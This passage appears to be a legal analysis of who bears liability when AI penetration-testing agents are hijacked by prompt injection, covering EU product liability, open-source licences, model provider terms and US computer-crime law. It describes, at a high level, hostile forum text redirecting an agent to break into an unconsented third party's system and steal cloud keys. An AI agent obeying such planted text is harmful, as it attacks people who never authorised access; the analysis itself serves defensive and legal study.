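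A client's database is not part of the agent, so if a hijacked agent erases it, courts that treat data as property should count it as other property. Leaked credentials are an even harder case, because the owner still has them and can object only that a criminal has them too. As in *Spartan Steel*, claimants can often recover revenue lost through physical damage, but in most states they can't recover revenue lost without such damage.

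The losses in the invented case are all bills and lost trade, so the retailer, the testing firm and the supplier would probably all lose a product liability claim against the maker. The reasoning in *East River* fits the testing firm, which negotiated with the maker or at least chose to accept its terms, but it hardly fits the supplier, which had no chance to negotiate with anyone. For the supplier, courts would rely instead on their fear of endless claims, which has some basis because a widely sold agent could harm thousands of businesses in a week.

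### The EU Directive

EU law is clearer about whether software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly defines software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the EU corrected in May.

The Directive applies to software whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, according to its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles. It therefore covers both an agent like the one AWS sells and one that the operator installs, though it exempts non-commercial open-source software. It does not cover services as such, so a human tester's work is not a product. But a business that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a testing firm that uses an agent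 it built on its clients' systems could be liable as the agent's maker.

Agents already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. But a substantial modification creates a new product, even if it arrives as an update. If a maker gives its agent a new model, with abilities and dangers that the original risk assessment did not cover, the updated agent may come under the new rules.

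#### When an agent is defective

A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what a particular buyer hopes for. Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Claimants don't have to prove that a safer design existed, although doing so would help.

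The Directive does not settle whether an agent is defective when its weakness has no complete fix. The maker could argue that the public is not entitled to expect immunity when no agent has it. The claimant would answer that the maker built this product for use on hostile systems, so people are entitled to expect it to resist hostile text or contain the consequences. The claimant's argument seems better if the agent lacked ordinary protections, such as an address block. If the maker had used every protection known at the time, the case would be much closer. A warning would not protect the maker in either case, because under the recitals warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

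A maker has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. Proving that nobody could have fixed the defect is not enough. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated prompt injection against a security agent in 2025, so a maker could use this defence only for a quite new kind of weakness. A maker usually cannot argue that the defect appeared after the sale either, because it remains responsible for bad updates and missing security updates as long as it can still update the software.

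The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, gives claimants some help. Under the Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The Act's main design requirements take effect in December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours (*EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

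The Directive also helps claimants who struggle to prove what happened inside an AI system. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the maker disclose evidence, which could include the agent's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

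#### The hijacker's crime

In US and English negligence law, the operator's best argument was that a criminal caused the harm. Makers largely cannot use this argument under the Directive, because their liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product", which closely describes hijacking.

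The claimant still has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect contributed to the damage. Once they have, the maker owes the full amount, even if the hijacker was far more to blame. The maker can ask for a reduction only if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring a security update. The Directive also prevents the maker from using a contract to limit what an injured person can recover.

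#### Who can claim, and for what

These rules protect only natural persons, meaning human beings. They cover death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. They exclude property used only for work and data used for any professional purpose. A freelance designer could therefore claim for a ruined work laptop that was also used to watch films at home, but not for a file used for both a client and a private project. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy does not create liability by itself.

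To see the effect, add some consumers to the invented case and suppose that the supplier stores photographs for families.

| Claimant | Loss | Likely result under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Investigation costs and lost trade | Nothing |
| Testing firm | Misuse of its cloud keys | Nothing |
| Supplier | Bills and lost trade | Nothing |
| Consumer whose only copies of family photographs the hijacker erased | Cost of recovering them | Compensation, if the agent was defective |
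| Consumer whose photographs the supplier restored free from a backup | None | Nothing |
| Consumer whose photographs the hijacker published | Distress | Nothing, though data protection law may help |

The businesses have no claim of their own under the Directive because they are companies and, separately, because their losses are purely financial. A company can use the Directive only by taking over an individual's claim, as an insurer may do after paying a policyholder.

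Each consumer's claim would be small, but there could be many. If the hijacker erased 10,000 families' photographs and each family spent €300 recovering them, the maker would face €3 million in claims, more than all the business losses in the original case. An organisation could bring the claims on the families' behalf. Many makers of security agents are American, but this may not protect them in practice, because the Directive also lets consumers sue whoever imported the product into the EU.

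#### Which countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Several countries will miss that deadline. In September, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had draft laws. They found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

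Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

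A consumer generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law adopts it. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive where they can, and someone who suffers a loss because a state adopted it late may be able to sue that state.

National versions will also differ somewhat. Finland does not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof. Lanphear and colleagues, who write for companies that defend product liability claims, think this may conflict with the Directive and encourage claimants to choose the most favourable court. Their point about the conflict is sound, because the Directive expressly lets countries vary the defence but contains no similar permission for the rule on proof.

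The UK has not adopted the new rules. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 implements the 1985 version and defines products as goods and electricity, so it is doubtful whether software supplied without a physical medium such as a disc qualifies. The Act does not cover purely financial loss or damage to business property. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act.

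### Whether makers should bear more of the loss

Product law therefore leaves businesses to bear most of their losses from insecure software. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed changing this with a US law that would make software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, and would stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Companies that developed their software securely would get a safe harbour from liability. The strategy accepted that even the best security programme can't prevent every vulnerability.

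Congress passed no such law, and federal policy has since moved in the other direction. In June 2025 President Trump dropped a plan to make the government's software suppliers submit proof of secure development, and the administration's cyber strategy, published in March 2026, emphasises lighter regulation. But Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when those models are misused.

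The most detailed proposals came from a series of papers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. James Dempsey, a specialist in cybersecurity law, suggested in 2024 that the law should set a minimum standard by making makers liable if their products contained any of a list of well-known coding errors. Above that minimum, courts would look for defects much as they do in other products, but makers that followed rigorous development practices would have a safe harbour from liability for flaws that are hard to detect. The law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argued in 2023 that ordinary product liability would suit software better than its critics fear. Claimants would still have to prove a defect, and showing a vulnerability would not be enough.

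Dempsey's scheme would classify the known flaws in security agents fairly well. CAI's failure to clean a username belongs on a list of basic errors, but the underlying weakness to prompt injection does not, because no maker can remove it. Keeping secret keys where a hijacked agent can read them is a less clear case, though a regulator could reasonably add it to the list.

The safe harbour would be harder to design. OWASP's standard for autonomous testing is the obvious basis for one, but if lawmakers adopted it as it stands, a maker could obtain protection by assessing its own compliance. Even a good safe harbour would leave the supplier uncompensated whenever the maker had followed the rules.

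Software liability would probably raise prices, as its critics say, but the losses already exist and now fall on whoever is unlucky. Shifting them to makers is worthwhile where makers can prevent them more cheaply, which is probably true of losses from exposed keys. It is less likely to be true when a client gives an agent an administrator's account, and makers should not have to charge careful clients more to cover losses caused by careless ones.

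Critics also fear that liability would discourage new products, especially from small companies that one large claim could bankrupt. But the usual American test requires only a reasonable alternative design, so a small maker that contained its agent as well as the best competing products should normally pass it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a different reply, which a Green member of the European Parliament gave during an October debate over AI liability, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". This comparison is less convincing for security agents, because nobody knows how to make one that can't be hijacked, while engineers do know how to make a charger that doesn't explode.

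The objection that makers would be paying for other people's crimes is stronger. A software company can't arrest anyone, and a sufficiently skilled attacker can defeat almost any design. But the hijacker remains liable too, and the maker can pursue the hijacker if they are found, though that is unlikely. The main disagreement is about who should pay when the hijacker isn't found. A maker that left the keys exposed is a better choice than a supplier that had never heard of the test. If the maker took every practical precaution, the argument for making it pay depends on its ability to spread the cost across its customers, and a small maker may not have enough customers to do that.

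## What if the agent is open source or runs on another company's model?

Some makers publish their agents free as open-source software, which anyone may read, change and pass on under the terms of a public licence. These makers have no paying customers to spread a loss across. CAI, PentestGPT, PentAGI, Strix and Shannon all have free versions. A company can download one and run it on a language model rented from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If someone hijacks the agent, the operator's rights depend largely on the agent's licence and the model provider's terms.

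### What the licences exclude

PentestGPT and PentAGI use the MIT licence, under which developers supply software "as is", without promising that it works, suits a particular purpose or is secure. The developers also exclude liability for any claim, including negligence. The other standard licences have similar terms. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists Strix under the Apache 2.0 licence, which preserves liability that the law doesn't let anyone exclude, such as liability for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Shannon's free edition uses the AGPL, and Keygraph adds that users "assume all liability".

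PentAGI has a separate user agreement, which is the harshest of the group. It caps the developers' total liability at what the user paid, which is nothing for a free download (PentAGI, 2026). The user must also indemnify the developers against any claim connected with the user's use of the software. The agreement describes the agents' actions as "strictly determined by the tasks and instructions you provide", but Pasquini and Bazyli's attack on PentAGI shows this is wrong. If the agreement and the MIT licence conflict over the source code, the MIT licence prevails. The MIT licence contains no indemnity, so a user who built the agent from source could argue that none applies.

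CAI's terms are less clear. pepy.tech's *cai-framework* lists the package as "Dual-licensed MIT and Proprietary". Alias Robotics' *CAI Pricing & Plans* limits the free edition to research and reserves enterprise deployment for paid plans, which start at €350 a month per user. However, the FAQ in a copy of CAI's code repository allows penetration tests and requires a commercial licence only once the user benefits commercially. It is therefore unclear whether a retailer testing its own shop needs a commercial licence. The free edition also gets updates about six months late and has only "basic" protections, while the paid edition has four layers of protection.

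### Why the licence does not bind the supplier

A licence binds whoever accepts it. The licence for Alias Robotics' *Cybersecurity AI (CAI)* counts downloading, using or modifying the code as acceptance, and employees who do any of these at work would usually bind their employer. The supplier in the invented case did none of them, so it can sue the developers for negligence as if the licence did not exist.

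The supplier would probably lose a claim against the developers for other reasons. Its losses are purely financial, and the developers didn't know about the supplier or the test. American strict product liability applies to those in the business of selling or distributing products, so it doesn't normally cover a hobbyist. It might cover a company that gives away one edition to attract buyers for another.

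A supplier's best defense may be that it warned users. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who supplies an object, even as a gift, must take reasonable care to warn of known dangers that users are unlikely to notice. This rule developed for physical objects and physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to software. Keygraph's documentation warns that Shannon is susceptible to prompt injection from the code it scans, and tells users not to run it on live systems. Developers who knew about a specific flaw and didn't warn users would be in a much weaker position.

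### When free software loses the EU exemption

The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting code in a public repository isn't commercial by itself. But under the recitals, the exemption ends if the developer charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

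Of the five, PentestGPT has the best claim to the exemption. It is free, and by default it sends its developers only anonymous usage data, such as session length and which tools ran, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026).

CAI has the weakest claim. Its developers collect usernames, internet addresses and other data, and describe this as a contribution "instead of payment". Users can turn off some of the collection, so Alias Robotics could argue that the data isn't a price. The research-only restriction is a second problem. Recital 14 of the Directive, which the European Commission lists among legal definitions of open source, describes software that users can freely use, modify and redistribute. CAI requires a paid licence for commercial work, so it doesn't fit that description well.

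Shannon and Strix are harder to classify. Their free editions have open-source licences, but Keygraph sells a platform that runs an enhanced version of Shannon, and Strix offers a hosted platform and paid enterprise support. A paid hosted version is clearly commercial, so a consumer whose data it destroyed could claim under the Directive. It is less clear whether selling one edition also makes the free download commercial.

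The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, uses the same idea of commercial activity. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, the Commission's guidance on the Act counts offering paid enterprise editions as commercial. The Act's recitals also count charging for technical support, unless the charge only recovers costs. A court applying the Directive isn't bound by the guidance or the recitals, but might well follow them. If it did, a volunteer who charges users only what it costs to answer their questions would stay exempt, but a company that profits from support might not.

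### Building free code into a paid product

If a business puts an exempt agent into a product it sells, the Directive treats that business as the manufacturer, even for defects in the free code. The volunteers who wrote the code stay exempt. PentestGPT's developers warn about third parties offering paid products under its name. If those products contain PentestGPT's code and reach the EU market, their sellers are liable under the Directive for defects in that code.

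A company that sells an agent built on open-source code can't easily pass the cost of damage back to the code's contributors, because it accepted the code "as is". Under the Apache licence, a seller that offers its customers a warranty must also do so in its own name and protect the contributors from any liability that results. The seller is in a better position than the contributors to prevent the harm, since it can test the code, block the agent from reaching certain addresses and charge for that work.

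The Cyber Resilience Act allocates responsibility the same way. *Free and open-source software (FOSS)*, a guide to the Act, explains that the Act covers free and open-source components for the manufacturer that integrates them. That manufacturer must choose its components carefully and report any flaws it finds to their maintainers.

### Open-source stewards

Developers feared that the original 2022 proposal for the Act could expose them to fines merely for publishing code. According to OpenForum Europe (2023), the EU institutions then agreed that supplying free software "not monetised by their manufacturers" is not a commercial activity. The European Commission says the Act covers free software only if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

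The final law also created a category with lighter duties for organisations that support free software without being its manufacturer. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person whose purpose is to provide sustained support for developing specific free software intended for commercial use, and which keeps that software viable. A software foundation is the typical example. Stewards must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in development, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for that development. They don't face the Act's administrative fines.

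Makers' reporting duties began in September 2026, but the article that extends reporting to stewards isn't among the provisions that the Act starts early. Read literally, the Act gives stewards no duties until 11 December 2027, when most of it takes effect, although a cautious steward would already report.

Whether a developer counts as a manufacturer or a steward may matter little for these five agents. Keygraph, Alias Robotics and Strix's developers look more like manufacturers because they sell editions of their own software, and an individual volunteer can't be a steward. The Act also doesn't give victims compensation, though a breach of the Act can help them prove a defect under the Directive.

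### Should volunteers be liable?

ITPro's *"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source* reports that the Linux Foundation and others feared a "chilling effect" if developers became liable for vulnerabilities. The concern is reasonable for security agents. A volunteer can't see who is using the code and earns no money from it to pay for insurance. If a single claim could cost volunteers their homes, many would stop publishing. Small companies that can't afford a testing firm would lose a way to find their weaknesses, while criminals could keep using the copies they already had.

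The argument against complete immunity is that the danger is known and some precautions take little effort. Three of the 12 open-source agents that Pasquini and colleagues tested didn't even use a container. With full immunity, only the operator would be liable for that design, even if the operator lacked the expertise to recognise the problem. Free agents also aren't necessarily less safe, as Strix did better than most in the same tests.

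The EU makes liability depend on commercial activity, which seems broadly sensible. This spares hobbyists, who can't spread losses, and covers companies that use free software as part of a business. Its weakness is that a popular free agent can cause as much damage as a paid one. Ordinary negligence law can fill part of that gap by requiring developers not to hide dangers they know about. Writing a warning takes little effort, so this duty is unlikely to drive many volunteers away.

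### What the model provider promises

An operator that installs a free agent usually accepts the model provider's terms directly. PentAGI's agreement makes the user responsible for complying with those terms and disclaims liability for the outside service. The maker of a hosted commercial agent is normally the provider's customer, so the operator may have no contract with the provider.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often revise their business terms. Under the versions in force in 2025, each company promised to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, but not against claims by people whose computers an agent had attacked. Customers had to cover third-party claims arising from use that broke the provider's rules. Each provider generally capped its liability at about what the customer had paid over 12 months and excluded indirect losses.

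The model providers' rules on security work mostly depended on permission. Anthropic's usage policy allowed people to look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. OpenAI prohibited compromising or breaching another person's system, and Google prohibited harming or disrupting other people's services. A retailer testing its own website could normally comply with all three. But if a hijacker turns the agent on a supplier's system, the supplier hasn't consented. The provider could say that the customer broke the rules and must cover the supplier's claim. The customer would reply that the hijacker chose the target, and that a promise about the customer's use shouldn't cover a criminal's use.

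Anthropic's terms also required customers to cover claims related to the inputs they sent. In a security agent, those inputs include everything the tools return, so the hijacker's forum post reaches the model as material from the customer's own software. Probably no one wrote the clause with this in mind, but its wording could help the provider.

### The model as a defective component

These terms don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. Under the Directive, a digital service can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A security agent can't plan its attacks without a model, so the model is probably a component. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the model's provider can be liable alongside the agent's maker.

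The agent's maker must have integrated the component or agreed to its integration, which may be hard to show for free agents. Shannon's documentation recommends Anthropic's models and calls other providers "experimental and unsupported", so a user who connects one of those has a weaker argument that Keygraph agreed to it. But the Directive also covers cloud software, so a consumer could argue that the model is itself a defective product. In that case, the exemption for a free agent would not protect a provider that charges for its model.

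A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. The model's provider would point out that someone else connected the model to a command line and left secret keys within its reach, and in many cases that would be a good answer. The claimant would have a stronger argument in comparing models. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one, which suggests that providers have some control over the risk. But the competition tested other kinds of agent, and a more resistant model might be worse at security work.

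American law gives a similar answer. Under the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. Selling access to a general-purpose model wouldn't normally count as participation, but helping a maker design its security agent might. Alias Robotics is more exposed than a general provider because it supplies both CAI and a model called alias1, which it advertises for security work with "zero refusals". It can hardly say that it didn't expect attacks, although a model that never refuses isn't necessarily easy to hijack.

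A provider could also be careless in supplying the service. The UKJT's comparison with knives helps a provider of general-purpose models, but unlike a knife maker, who can't watch what happens after a sale, a provider runs the model on its own computers and can often detect misuse. If it kept serving an account after clear warnings that the account was attacking strangers, a negligence claim would be plausible. A claim that it should have spotted one hijacking among millions of ordinary requests would be much weaker, especially if the attack looked like an authorised test. If the operator downloads a model and runs it on its own machine, the developer can't monitor how it is used.

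### The retailer runs a free agent itself

If the retailer in the invented case had used its own staff and a free agent instead of hiring a testing firm, the hijacker would have stolen the retailer's cloud keys rather than the firm's, and the retailer would have borne the $200,000 loss. The first two rows of the table assume that the $40,000 cap holds, that the retailer proves a breach and has given no indemnity, and that any successful claim by the supplier is against the firm alone.

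| Who ran the test | Supplier's claim | Retailer bears | Testing firm bears | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | Fails | $1,460,000 | $240,000 | $600,000 |
| Testing firm | Succeeds | $1,460,000 | $840,000 | $0 |
| Retailer's staff | Fails | $1,700,000 | – | $600,000 |
| Retailer's staff | Succeeds | $2,300,000 | – | $0 |

The retailer has almost nobody to claim against. The agent's licence excludes liability, and PentAGI's agreement would also require the retailer to cover claims against the developers. Keygraph estimates that a full Shannon run on an earlier Claude model costs about $50. If the retailer ran the agent weekly at that price and bought nothing else from the model provider, a cap on the provider's liability of 12 months' fees would be $2,600, or about 0.1% of the total loss.

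The supplier's case is slightly stronger here, because the retailer is responsible for its own employees' carelessness. The supplier still has to overcome the economic loss rule. But if the employees used Shannon on the live website, the supplier could show that they ignored an explicit warning.

Running the test in-house can still make financial sense for the retailer. Even if the supplier succeeds, a hijacking costs the retailer only $840,000 more than it would have with a testing firm. Under the earlier assumption that 1 test in 200 ends in a hijacking, the extra cost averages $4,200 a test, far less than the firm's $40,000 fee.

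But a free agent also encourages more frequent testing. If each weekly run carried an independent risk of 1 in 200, the chance of at least one hijacking in a year would be

1 − (199/200)⁵² ≈ 23%.

A year of weekly tests would then be much riskier than one test by a firm. The real figure could be quite different, because the runs aren't independent and a hostile post might stay on the forum all year. The retailer can reduce the risk cheaply by running the weekly tests on a copy of the website with no real forum posts or working credentials.

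## Is unauthorised access by a hijacked agent a crime, and whose?

The stranger who posted the text on the retailer's forum has committed several crimes, but nobody can find that person. The testing firm's software carried out the break-in at the supplier, but whether the firm has also committed a crime depends mainly on what its staff intended.

### The offences in the US statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers almost anything connected to the internet. Four of its offences might apply to a break-in by a security agent. The table gives the maximum sentence for each, assuming a first offence that causes at least $5,000 of loss and no injury.

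| Offence | Access | Damage | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional, without authorisation or beyond it | None needed | 1 year, or 5 in more serious cases |
| Sending harmful code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | No requirement | Intentional | 10 years |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional, without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional, without authorisation | Any, even accidental | 1 year |

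The testing firm intended its agent to enter the retailer's website, which the retailer had allowed. The firm did not intend the agent to enter the supplier's system, so it does not seem to have committed any of the three offences that require intentional access. The offence of sending harmful commands does not require access, but the firm would have had to intend the damage.

The statute defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems. Wiping the supplier's database is damage, but copying its passwords probably isn't, because the passwords remain intact. A prosecutor would be more likely to charge the copying as obtaining information.

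### Can recklessness replace intent?

Some lawyers think careless companies face more legal risk than this suggests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could face criminal and civil liability if it disables a capable AI model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They cite the "built-in recklessness standard" in (a)(5)(B).

That standard applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Cohen and colleagues don't explain how this could be true of a company that never wanted a break-in. A testing firm could be extremely reckless about isolating its agent and still not commit the offence.

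They cite two cases, but in both the defendant meant to access the computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent a remote software update, although it did not intend the damage the update caused.

The other case is *United States v. Morris* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak network security was. To avoid overloading machines, the worm asked each computer whether it already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines with a false "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer. Computers were asked far more often than he expected, so the worm spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines at universities, military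 sites and medical research centres. Dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

Morris argued that he had not meant to stop anyone from using their computer. The court upheld his conviction because the statute then in force required intent only for the access, not for the damage. He had designed the worm to guess passwords and enter computers where he had no account, which was strong evidence that he intended the access. According to a 1986 Senate report that the court quoted, Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, and those words describe the operator of a hijacked agent quite well.

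An operator who sends an agent to break into whatever vulnerable machines it can find has much the same intent as Morris had. Under *Morris*, that operator can't escape liability by showing that the agent did more damage than expected.

### From instructed hacking to hijacking

The easiest case is an operator who tells an agent to break into a competitor's network. This is one of three scenarios that Alston & Bird set out in July 2026, and the firm treats the agent as a tool and the operator as the hacker.

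They also discuss an operator who gives vague instructions to an agent with strong hacking abilities, for example to test "everything connected to" the retailer. They suggest that courts may have to consider whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing or intentional. This argument fits the statute badly, because foreseeability is a test for negligence, and people can foresee a risk without intending the result. A prosecutor would do better to show that the operator knew the instruction was practically certain to send the agent into other companies' systems, because courts often treat that knowledge as intent.

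Prosecutors could also try to prove wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that this requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. An engineer who notices the agent contacting unlisted addresses in three tests in a row, and then switches off the log that would show what it does there, would be in a much worse position than one who never looked. But wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and the CFAA requires intentional access, so even this engineer could argue that wilful blindness does not prove intent.

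In Alston & Bird's hardest scenario, an agent with a properly defined scope breaks into a stranger's system in a way nobody anticipated. The firm thinks intent would be difficult to prove, though easier if similar incidents had happened before.

Hijacking needs a fourth category because someone intended the break-in. The hijacker used the agent to attack the supplier, and a separate federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. The hijacker's use of the firm's stolen cloud keys is ordinary unauthorised access. Even if the firm carelessly let the hijacker take over its agent, helping with a crime is generally criminal only if the helper means to help.

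The firm's legal position changes once it knows about the unauthorised access. If an engineer sees at 2 a.m. that the agent is inside the supplier's system and leaves it running so that the test will finish on time, the access from then on looks intentional. An emergency stop button therefore helps protect the firm from prosecution only if someone uses it.

An operator who wanted to attack the supplier could also plant the text and blame a stranger for the hijacking. Records of what the agent read, and of when and where the text was posted from, would help investigators work out whether the operator planted it.

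### Who "accesses" a computer through an agent

No court appears to have decided a CFAA case about a hijacked agent. The closest ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, issued on 4 August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Alston & Bird's analysis, published five days earlier, relied on the trial court's decision, which the Ninth Circuit overturned.

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Perplexity let the assistant shop there anyway, and chose not to have it identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop.

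According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the appeal court found that only the user's browser communicated with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's own servers did not. It also concluded that the user, not Perplexity, used the assistant as a tool to get in. The assistant itself could not be the intruder, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

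The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading of the statute, ordinary shoppers might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access.

The ruling concerns a preliminary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

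The ruling helps makers whose agents run on the operator's machine, such as developers of free tools. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting this reading, says that developers who only create tools for others often worry about the CFAA. The ruling is less helpful to makers that host their agents. The AWS agent runs on AWS's computers, which contact the target directly, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that the result might be different when the user's device is not in between. A maker that hosts its agent would have to rely mainly on its lack of intent.

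The reasoning is less helpful to operators, because under it the user of an agent is the person who accesses the computer. But Amazon's customers wanted the assistant to visit Amazon, whereas the testing firm never wanted its agent to visit the supplier. In a hijacking, the hijacker is arguably the person directing the agent.

A test proposed by Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, supports that view. Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, since agents are increasingly moving to their providers' servers, and would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. If it was acting for the user, the provider should normally share the user's permission. If the provider used the session for its own ends, Wu would treat the provider as the intruder. Wu was not writing about hijacking, where the agent acts for neither the user nor the provider. The natural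 extension is to treat the hijacker as the intruder, which also assigns the crime to the person who intended it.

### What a permission letter covers

The retailer's written permission makes the attack on its website lawful. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) partly determines how far that protection extends. A police sergeant had used a valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money, which department policy forbade. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this did not break the CFAA. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Court compared this test to a gate that is either up or down, so a bad reason for looking at permitted information is not enough.

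Suppose the scope excludes the retailer's payroll database, but the retailer gives the agent an administrator account that can open it. If the agent logs in and reads the payroll, the firm can argue that the gate was up because the account had access, and that the firm has at most broken its contract. This argument is plausible but uncertain, because the Court left open whether limits in contracts and policies can also count as gates.

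If the agent instead exploits a software flaw to reach the payroll, the firm's position is worse. Testers are hired to bypass access controls, which is lawful only with the client's permission. The scope list therefore matters more for break-ins than for logins. An operator who deliberately exploits a flaw in an excluded system has no such permission.

The letter doesn't cover the supplier's system, but not every contact with that system would be unauthorised. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data did not amount to access without authorisation. Reading the supplier's home page is therefore probably not unauthorised access by a hijacked agent, but logging in with a stolen password is.

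A letter authorising a test also depends on the signer's authority to permit it. In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security firm Coalfire, entered a county courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night to test its security. The state's court administration had hired Coalfire, and the two men showed a letter proving this to the deputies who answered the alarm. The county sheriff arrested them anyway, saying that the building belonged to the county and the state could not authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors charged them with felony burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020.

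The two men then sued over the arrest, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. The case shows that a genuine authorisation letter may not prevent an arrest, and that compensation can take more than six years. However, the settlement set no legal precedent, and the case concerned burglary rather than computer crime.

Security tests raise the same problem when one company runs its systems on another's machines. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had allowed a rival site to use their accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told the rival to stop. *Amazon v. Perplexity* did not overrule that decision. If the retailer's hosting company objects to a test, the testing firm should not continue merely because the retailer has agreed in writing.

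### Suing under the CFAA

The economic loss rule is an obstacle to a negligence claim by the supplier, but not to a civil claim under the CFAA, because the statute expressly covers economic loss. This includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, and revenue lost because a service was interrupted. The supplier must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which its $600,000 loss exceeds, and sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

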